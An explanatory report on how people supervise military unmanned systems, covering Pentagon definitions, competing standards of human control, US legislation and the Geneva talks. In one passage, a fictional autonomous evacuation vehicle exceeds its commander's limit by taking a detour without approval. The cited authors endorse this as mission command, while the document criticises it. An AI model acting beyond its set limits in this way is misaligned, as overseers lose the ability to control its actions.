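# Human supervision of military autonomy: how one person can oversee many unmanned systems

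## What supervised autonomy means in military decisions

In supervised autonomy, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and can redirect or stop it. Armed forces apply it to unmanned systems, which are vehicles and munitions that fly, drive or sail with no person aboard. It falls between remote control, where a pilot steers one vehicle from moment to moment, and a weapon that nobody can call back after launch. The tasks include patrolling a coast and evacuating the wounded, but most of the dispute is about attacks, which are also where most of the vocabulary comes from.

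A shortage of people drives much of the current interest in supervised autonomy. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a study of Ukrainian operator training, reports that Ukraine will build seven million drones in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. A Ukrainian recruit spends 51 days in basic training, then five weeks at a centre that introduces new pilots to the main types of drone, and often takes a further course on one system. Instructors quoted in Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* said training takes 39 days for a Mavic, a small Chinese quadcopter, and close to two months for a first-person-view drone, which the pilot flies through its camera. Operators' skills also go out of date quickly. Matlack and Gill expect any system built today to be vulnerable to new jamming and other countermeasures within six months.

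One pilot can fly many drones in succession, since many are used only once, so seven million drones require fewer than seven million pilots. Pilots run short when a commander wants many drones in the air at once, because under direct control each drone occupies at least one person for its whole flight. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), Richard Drake doubts that NATO countries have the manpower or training capacity for that. Drake proposes that one operator give several drones an objective, such as searching an area or acting as a decoy, while software navigates and keeps them from colliding. Drake supports this with argument but no trial results, and companies that sell such software make the same case.

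Armies are moving in this direction anyway. Ukrainian developers are adding autonomy so that one operator can run several drones or ground robots at once, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* describes the same shortage of trained operators in the United States. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and new military job categories for autonomy (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Pentagon memo set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on career fields in robotics (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The work people do in those jobs will depend on which parts of a mission the machine handles.

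### One strike, step by step

Suppose a unit has orders to stop tanks on a stretch of road. A drone searches the area. Its software detects a shape that may be a vehicle, then classifies it as a tank, a lorry or an ambulance. If it classifies the shape as a tank, the software nominates it, which means presenting it to a person as a possible target. The person approves or refuses. If the person approves, a munition engages the tank, and then a person or software assesses whether the tank is out of action or needs a second strike.

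Software can now perform all these steps, but some better than others. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that image-recognition software is reasonably good at identifying types of equipment its designers defined in advance. However, the best versions that fit on a small device perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory counterparts. Telling a wrecked vehicle from a working one, or a fighter from a civilian, is still hard. These weaknesses affect classification and assessment, and enemies make them worse with inflatable and plywood decoys.

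Autonomy has helped most with engagement, once a person has chosen the target. With terminal guidance, a drone keeps flying towards that target even after jamming cuts the radio link. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although the strikes remained imprecise.

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person intervenes. The difference shows when the operator does nothing, perhaps because another drone needs attention or the link has failed. A drone ready to strike a tank would hold fire in the first case and strike in the second. This default matters more as the number of machines grows, because an operator with a dozen of them will often be attending to only one. Both terms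 apply to a single action rather than a whole machine, so the same drone may choose its own route with a person on the loop but still need a person's approval to fire.

### The Pentagon's three categories

US policy uses neither phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

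A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the munition in, but the operator must choose the targets. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a munition that can circle before it attacks, fits this definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a person flew earlier versions until the final dive, and the munition's guidance could pursue the selected target if the connection dropped.

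An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar transmitters, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by this definition. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, may also qualify, since Ukrainian intelligence says it can find and attack targets with no operator in contact. That description is hard to reconcile with Steckler's statement that every unmanned system still needs at least one human pilot, unless the people who launch a V2U count as its pilots.

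The remaining category, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, is a subset of autonomous weapons. It selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. A missile attack leaves the crew only seconds, which is too little time to approve each shot.

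Just Security roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. The match is imperfect because the Department of Defense also classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including some whose seekers lock on to a target only after launch. The crew is in the loop when it selects the target, and its procedures have to make it likely that nothing else is in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. After launch, there may be no human supervision.

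The meaning of "specific group" also matters. The Department of Defense includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but excludes a general class, such as every tank of a given model. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, the definition does not settle whether they are still attacking the group that the commander approved. This ambiguity will matter more as drones fly further and search for longer.

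A weapon's category determines how much scrutiny it gets. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or deployed unmanned vehicles by firing at objects such as missiles, but not at people. These rules may change because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, November 2026) still uses the 2023 wording as its model of the "standard view", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share.

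They consider that view too broad. Anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines have met the definition for decades, though a separate clause excludes mines from the Pentagon's directive. A narrow definition creates a different problem. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", so it could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A government's claim that it keeps people in control means little unless we know which definition it is using.

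### What a weapon can do and how its owners use it

The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, shows why technical features alone cannot determine a weapon's category. Linked through Anduril's Lattice software, several Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack as a group. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator "on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that the drone can work as an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one, through a mixture of design and operating procedure. This evidence is the manufacturer's own account and is now three years old, and units in the field may operate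 the drone differently.

Just Security points out that such limits often reflect remaining weaknesses in the technology, including vulnerability to hacking and unexpected reactions to the surroundings.

The Department of Defense gives some weight to a weapon's intended use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review only if they have no mode intended to work autonomously, so a weapon with both modes must go through review. An operator who approves every shot does not change the weapon's category. A commander needs new approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

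If an Altius drone has to wait for approval, every possible target interrupts the operator, but without that requirement the operator can watch several drones and step in only when something looks wrong. A force short of operators could therefore have each one supervise more drones by changing a procedure or a software setting. It would need no new aircraft, and outsiders would not see the change.

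A 2021 United Nations report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts called this a fully autonomous attack. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that and says an operator carries out the drone's strike missions. Knowing what the Kargu-2 can do does not resolve the disagreement, which is about what its users allowed it to do in that attack.

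### Watching machines and approving recommendations

Much military AI is used in headquarters for decision support, rather than inside a weapon or to direct one. This software finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. Steckler cites an official of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, as saying that Maven's image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

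Processing 5,000 targets a day means processing one every 17 seconds, around the clock. Many people share that work, and not every target processed is bombed. US forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or some 340 a day. Still, the pace puts pressure on the people involved, because Maven fires nothing itself and its output reaches a weapon only through them.

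Supervision takes two forms. A person may watch machines that are already acting, where the danger is noticing a fault too late. A person may also approve or reject what software recommends, where the danger is accepting a bad recommendation. A watcher's workload rises with the number of machines and how often they need help, while an approver's rises with the number of recommendations, which one fast program can multiply even if no drones are added.

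Drake's operator would redirect a group of drones while also authorising their attacks. US Air Force pilots may have to do both when they direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that the mental load was already overwhelming operators. Cropsey wants the decision about what to shoot to become largely intuitive for the person in the fight. That would reduce the pilot's mental load but leave more of the data sifting to software that the pilot has no time to check.

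American policy treats the two forms unevenly. Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", applies only to weapon systems. It is unclear whether the directive covers targeting tools, and Just Security raises the same doubt about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. When an officer approves a strike on a tank, the directive plainly applies if the recommendation came from software in the munition, but perhaps not if it came from software at headquarters, even if the evidence is the same.

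### Decisions that do not involve killing

Both forms of supervision also apply to tasks other than attacks, which make up most of what unmanned systems do in a day. The table gives illustrative examples.

| Task | The machine acts and a person watches | Software recommends and a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | A drone flies its search pattern and follows a moving vehicle | Software proposes which of several vehicles to follow |
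| Jamming | A jammer changes frequency to keep up with an enemy drone's radio link | Software proposes a band to jam, and a person checks whether friendly drones need it |
| Logistics | A ground robot drives supplies to a forward position | Software proposes which unit gets the next load |
| Casualty care | A ground robot carries a wounded soldier to the rear | Software ranks the wounded by urgency, and a medic decides who goes first |

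Few of these tasks fall under the Department of Defense directive. It covers force applied by a weapon system, even if that force is non-lethal or non-physical. A jammer that counts as a weapon is therefore covered, but it does not need senior review if it acts autonomously only against equipment. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, such as the surveillance drone and the supply robot, or triage software, which is not a weapon.

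Decisions that don't involve force can also have serious consequences. A wounded soldier can die because a system ranked the casualties wrongly, and a jammer on the wrong band can cut the link to a friendly drone in flight. Surveillance also feeds directly into strikes. If a drone follows the wrong lorry for an hour, the person approving strikes sees that lorry nominated as a target, with an hour of video to support the nomination.

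## What would make supervision meaningful: the competing standards and rules

A person who can stop a machine may still have little influence over what it does. Suppose one operator supervises 40 armed drones that are hunting enemy tanks in a district with several villages. The operator is on the loop, meaning each drone attacks unless the operator stops it. The control screen shows each drone's video for five seconds before moving to the next, so a full round takes 200 seconds. If a drone hits a tank 30 seconds after recognising it, the operator has about a one in six chance of seeing any of that drone's video during that time.

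Alarms would help, because the software could bring up a drone's video when the drone is about to attack. But the operator would then rely on the software to detect when it needs checking, and three alarms at once would leave ten seconds for each. Governments, campaigners and researchers judge this kind of supervision by four different standards, and whether it is good enough depends on which one they apply.

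### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Campaigners worried that autonomous weapons might be unable to tell soldiers from civilians and might leave nobody accountable for mistakes. Some people also thought it wrong to leave a person's life to a machine, however well it worked. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots are now the best-known supporters of binding rules to keep people in control.

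The most developed account of meaningful human control comes from philosophy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough, because a person in the loop may only press a button when a light comes on, or may not understand what the system can do. They start from the idea of "guidance control" in John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone acting under a phobia or a powerful drug causes the action but does not control it in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to decisions made partly through a machine, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

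Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A drone about to attack a tank meets this condition only if it would register children beside the tank and hold fire. A good record does not prove that it would. They cite an image classifier that appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a drone that recognises tanks partly by the churned mud around them could do well in every test and then attack a tractor surrounded by mud.

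The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely but is still responsible for having chosen to drink. Responsibility for a bad strike could similarly lie with the officer who gave one operator 40 drones, or with designers who made it impossible for the operator to check beforehand what the drones would do.

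A system can track the reasons of a commander, a designer or a legislator rather than the operator's. In principle, then, the 40 drones could be under meaningful human control while nobody watches them. They would have to hold fire when an ambulance pulls up beside a tank, and a commander would have to understand them well enough to answer for their use. But if the only safeguard is that the operator might notice the ambulance, the arrangement does not meet the standard, because the operator is probably watching another drone.

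There is also a more practical version. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw on earlier reviews to list four elements that most definitions share:

- operators have enough training, experience and clear information to make sound decisions
- they can intervene, and have time to understand the situation before they do
- extensive testing has shown that the system is predictable and reliable
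- somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

The operator of 40 drones clearly does not meet the time requirement. The arrangement is therefore acceptable on one reading of the phrase and unacceptable on another, which gives some support to the American complaint, reported by Liu and Xu, that the standard is subjective and ambiguous. The standard still has no universally accepted definition.

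Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons, once weighed, favour one course of action, when sometimes they do not. A better definition would not remove this objection. Suppose a tank is about to fire on friendly soldiers and a family is sheltering in the house next to it. Two conscientious commanders could disagree about whether a drone should strike the tank. Whatever the drone did, we could not conclude that it had failed to respond to a reason, so we could not use tracking to determine whether anyone was in control. Kozlovski argues that such cases also make it harder to trace responsibility to a person.

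This objection limits the standard more than it defeats it, because many of the worst mistakes, such as hitting an ambulance, are not close calls. It still suggests that close calls should go to a person who can make the choice and defend it afterwards, but an operator with 40 drones has the least time for those decisions.

### Two standards that depend on what is "appropriate"

The United States prefers the wording of Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, targets and time limit, and the wording does not require anyone to watch every attack afterwards.

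Other parts of the directive make the standard somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show the state of the system, provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and be easy for a trained operator to understand. The services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

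Flexible standards make sense because some decisions allow much less time than others. The crew of a ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, while a staff planning to bomb a building may have days. A standard that fixed the amount of deliberation would be impossible for the crew to meet or far too lax for the staff.

Arms Control Today notes that the requirement for "appropriate" supervision "has lacked a clear definition". The department that wants a weapon also decides whether its supervision is appropriate. The directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator. The 40 drones could therefore pass if senior officials were satisfied with the limits set before launch, the test results and the operator's ability to stop an attack.

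Hepworth and colleagues report that the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva, now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in place of "meaningful human control". The new phrase combines the American word "judgment" with the campaigners' word "control", which probably makes it easier for both sides to accept.

The amount of supervision required should depend on context. Forty drones that hunt tanks near villages put far more bystanders at risk than 40 that protect a ship from other drones in open sea, so it would be odd to demand the same supervision for both. But governments can agree that context matters without agreeing on what any particular context requires. One could approve the tank-hunting drones because the villages are mostly empty, another could reject them because some villagers have stayed, and both could claim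 to be applying the standard. To settle such a disagreement, a text would have to list the features that count, such as the type of target, the size of the area, the length of the mission and the presence of civilians, and specify how much supervision each requires.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues, who write from an Australian military perspective, think "control" is the wrong goal. They borrow the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed orders written in advance, modelled on the directives patients leave about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the philosophy that NATO and many Western armies profess. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result required and the risk they will accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. They would treat a machine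 similarly, and judge the commander's intent and limits rather than moment-to-moment control.

Critics of close control argue that it wastes the speed that armies buy autonomous systems for. It also depends on a continuous radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. A machine that can act within limits set beforehand can keep operating when the link fails.

Their illustration is a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier is unconscious and needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander sends the soldier out on an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly concealed one and sets the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. On the way it slows to raise less dust, which adds 2 to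 3 percent and is within its authority. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working as it should, since the vehicle served the larger purpose of saving the soldier. The detour is also the best argument against their standard, because the machine exceeded its authority when nobody could stop it, and approval came later. That may be right when a casualty could die while the vehicle waits. But if one of the 40 drones lost its link at the edge of its search area and detected a tank just outside, the same reasoning could lead it to attack in a place its commander had ruled out, perhaps because there was a village there. The Pentagon's directive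 is stricter, requiring a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to stop or get the operator's input.

The comparison with human subordinates also has limits. Unlike a machine, a lieutenant who exceeds orders can explain the decision and be punished for it. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not extend to machines, but they expect commanders to develop confidence in a machine through training and testing. Their story describes a vehicle that does not exist, so it is not evidence that a real one would interpret a commander's intent correctly.

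A commander could deal with the lost link by specifying in advance whether the machine must hold fire, return or continue. The standard would then depend on the quality of the orders and on whether the machine follows them. For the 40 drones, the operator's five-second glimpses would matter much less, since nobody would expect the operator to control each attack. The test is whether the commander chose a sensible area, set of targets, time limit and conditions for reporting back, and whether trials had shown that the drones would stay within them. Of the four standards, this one is the most favourable to large numbers of machines, so it appeals to a force that is short of operators.

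### A working checklist

These standards differ most over who must exercise judgement and when, and less over what that person needs. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of using drone swarms in disasters, lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier work. Supervisors need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Without these, they can become a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine who takes the blame for failures elsewhere.

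Longo also criticises standards of control based on an operator who always knows what is happening and deliberates before acting. People rarely work like that, least of all in a crisis. A more useful test is whether an organisation gives its people what they need to recognise a problem, respond to it and answer for what they did. The checklist below divides this test into five parts and applies it to the 40 drones.

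| Requirement | What to ask | The operator of 40 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Can the person see what matters to this decision, including signs that the machine is wrong? | Sees five seconds of video per drone in each round, and may miss an ambulance just out of view |
| Time | Can the person understand the situation and act before the harm is irreversible? | Usually not, unless alarms are accurate and rarely coincide |
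| Competence | Has the person learned how this system behaves and where it fails? | Depends on training |
| Power to intervene | Can the person stop or redirect the machine, and what happens if the link fails? | Can stop any drone while the link works |
| Responsibility | Did the person who will answer for the result have the other four? | No, so much of the responsibility should go to whoever set the ratio and the limits |

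Strength in one row of the table does not make up for weakness in another. An excellent stop control is useless to someone who is looking at the wrong drone, and an hour to think does not help if the video is misleading. Self-control belongs under competence, because tired or frightened people need training to keep their judgement. The table leaves out the operator's intentions. Discipline and criminal law deal with an operator who wants to hit civilians, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

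A commander and an operator can satisfy the list together. The commander has time before launch to study the area and set limits, while the operator has newer information and can stop an attack. This works only if each knows what the other is relying on them to do. If the commander assumes that the operator will stop any attack on an ambulance, and the operator assumes that the commander chose an area without ambulances, neither is protecting the people in ambulances.

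The checklist also applies when software recommends an action and a person approves it. A medic who reviews a computer's ranking of the wounded may have better information than the software, because the medic can examine the patients. An officer approving a strike from headquarters may have only the image and label the software supplied.

### What the Pentagon reviews before it fields a weapon

The rules in force cover only some of these things. In the United States, the tank-hunting drones would have to pass the directive's senior review because they select targets themselves and are attacking, not defending a base or a ship. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements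 within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

In the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the reviewers look for results instead of plans. Tests must have shown that the weapon, its controls and its operators' training allow appropriate judgment. Engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and somebody must monitor changes in its use or surroundings that could make it fail. These requirements cover much of the checklist. They allow some risk, since the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

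A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, but the number of weapons per operator is not on that list. A unit must use a weapon in line with its approval, testing and training, so officials could set a ratio of weapons to operators when they approve the weapon. If they did not, a force could arguably go from 10 drones per operator to 40 without another review.

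A more common way to avoid senior review is to require a person's approval for every target. If the 40 drones had no autonomous mode and always waited for the operator, they would count as semi-autonomous and be exempt. They would still need testing, legal review and trained operators, and the department would have to document why they qualified. But the exemption does not depend on how long the operator has for each approval. Drones whose operator approves a target every five seconds therefore get less scrutiny from senior officials than drones that attack by themselves while an operator watches, although both operators may have too little time to notice a mistake.

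In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewers may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The directive does not define "urgent", and a war in which both sides are racing to field drones could create such a need for years.

### The June 2026 memorandum and the dispute with Anthropic

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also calls for a yearly review, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Researchers were still using the 2023 wording in November, which is weak evidence that no replacement was public by then. Any new text would override the details above.

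The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI. It also requires fielded systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That standard applies to the machine and does not address whether an operator has the time or knowledge to steer it. The memorandum places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. This makes clear who is responsible, but it is fair only if commanders also get the information and authority to refuse a system that their people cannot supervise.

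Anthropic, Claude's developer, had sought assurances as a supplier that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The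 June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, and to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The government's concern is reasonable, because troops cannot depend on software that a supplier might switch off during an operation. But a limit agreed before a sale is different from a remote switch. Such a limit could restrict a whole class of uses while the law remains unsettled, though it would not help an operator judge whether the vehicle on the screen is a tank.

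### The Senate committee's draft

Congress may put some of the directive's requirements into law. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for 2027, which would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spell out part of what that involves. According to Arms Control Today, systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
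- include a way to intervene or end an operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let a person take manual control
- give the people in control adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also make the directive's senior review a legal requirement, so an administration could not remove it by rewriting its own policy. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Other clauses cover testing and incident reports.

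These clauses improve on the word "appropriate" because an inspector could check whether a weapon has a stop control and keeps records. The records would also help an investigator judge whether an operator could have recognised a bad target. But none of the clauses in Arms Control Today's account sets a minimum decision time or a maximum number of machines per person, so the 40 drones could have every required feature and the operator could still be unable to use those features in time.

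The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems and AI, so the committee is not trying to slow the technology down. Most of the supervision language comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the main text. That gives it better prospects than a bill from one party, but it will become law only if both chambers of Congress agree on a final text that keeps it, and the president signs that text or Congress overrides a veto.

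### What happened in Geneva

International rules are further from agreement. States are discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members and separate protocols for particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged states to use the November review conference to move towards binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

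A majority at the conference initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold, a critic of the outcome, describes how the text changed during the last night. At about 2 a.m., delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

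States adopted the weaker version on 21 November. The expert group will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it should be legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because the group now has an instrument to draft and a date to finish it, but Russia or the United States can still prevent that instrument from becoming law.

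Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war with human decisions in mind. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the ICRC warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the target will be. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons intended to target people. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, although JURIST says that total includes states that are merely open to negotiating one.

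Russia and the United States say existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times article *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). States on both sides of the debate agree that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws already prohibit attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, whether a person or a computer picks the target. The United States favours voluntary norms, which governments can revise more easily as the technology changes. Russia wants any rules to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Another objection is practical, since a treaty that the largest military powers reject would not restrain their weapons.

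Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. States did this in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines without the United States or Russia. A similar agreement on autonomous weapons could bind willing states sooner and make it harder for others to defend what they do. But it would give up the chance, however small, of bringing every major power under the same rules.

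The strongest reason for new rules is that existing law prohibits certain results but provides little guidance on how much supervision it takes to avoid them. It forbids a deliberate attack on a village, but it does not specify how many drones one person may watch above it. The ICRC's two prohibitions would not specify this either, and neither would cover the 40 drones if they attacked only tanks and behaved predictably. Any limit on their operator's workload would have to come from the treaty's rules for permitted weapons, and negotiators would need to write rules that a commander could follow and an investigator could check.

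## Choosing which decisions a person must make, and setting limits before launch

An operator who has to approve every change of course will have little attention left for the decision to fire. So before a force works out how many machines one person can supervise, it has to choose which decisions that person must make. The machines can make some of the others, and a commander can settle the rest before launch by limiting where, when and against what the machines may act.

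Just Security lists factors that affect how much human judgement a weapon needs, including its function, the time available, its surroundings and how it might fail. The five questions below adapt that list to any decision a machine might make.

1. Can anyone reverse the action before it does harm?
2. What does an error cost, both when the machine acts wrongly and when it fails to act?
3. How much time is there, compared with the time a person needs to understand the situation?
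4. How well does the machine perform in these particular conditions?
5. Does the choice depend on context that the machine cannot sense or weigh?

If an action is easy to reverse and an error would do little harm, the machine can act without approval and report only exceptions to the person. For example, a surveillance drone that takes a poor route over empty fields wastes only some battery power.

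If an error would be serious and permanent, the choice depends on the third question, whether there is time for a person to decide. If there is, a person should approve the action, even if the machine is usually right, because waiting does little harm and the person may have information the machine lacks. For this supervision to be meaningful, the person still needs information, competence and the power to intervene. If there is no time, the machine may act alone only if it performs well in those conditions and context matters little. A person should then decide when to switch it on, and be able to stop it.

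When a person has no time to make a decision and the machine is not good enough to make it, the force should not delegate the decision. It can accept that some targets will escape, or change the conditions, for example by keeping the drones away from villages. A commander under pressure will be tempted to delegate it anyway. It also helps to check whether the force's own choice of drone caused the shortage of time. A tank parked in a wood for an hour does not force a quick decision, but a drone with four minutes of battery left does.

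### Applying the questions

The table gives a judgement for typical conditions. Different conditions can change the answer.

| Decision | Reversible? | Cost of an error | Time | Machine's performance | Need for context | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a vehicle | No | Dead bystanders, or a tank that survives to fire | Usually minutes | Fair on known types, worse against decoys | High near civilians, low in open sea | A person approves each target, unless tight limits keep civilians out of reach |
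| Attacking a person | No | A dead civilian, or a dead soldier who was surrendering | Seconds to hours | Poor | Very high | A person approves each attack |
| Intercepting a missile | No | A lost ship, or a friendly aircraft shot down | Seconds | Good | Low, if the crew knows who else is flying nearby | The machine fires; a person switches it on and can stop it |
| Re-routing | Usually | Lost time, which matters more with a patient aboard | Seconds to minutes | Good with current maps | Usually low | The machine acts and reports large detours |
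| Sensor tasking | Yes, but nobody can go back and watch what the sensor missed | An unseen threat, or an hour spent on the wrong lorry | Seconds to minutes | Good at following, weaker at judging what matters | Moderate | The machine acts within a person's priorities |
| Jamming | The signal is, its effects may not be | A lost friendly drone, or a blocked emergency call | Under a second to minutes | Good at finding signals, poor at knowing who needs them | High near friendly units and civilians | The machine acts within bands that a person has cleared |
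| Resupply | Until the load is lost or used | A unit without ammunition or blood | Minutes to hours | Good at counting stock, weak on a commander's plans | Moderate | A person sets priorities; the machine runs the trips |
| Order of casualty evacuation | Only until the vehicle leaves | A preventable death | Minutes | Depends on which injuries its sensors can detect | High | A medic decides |

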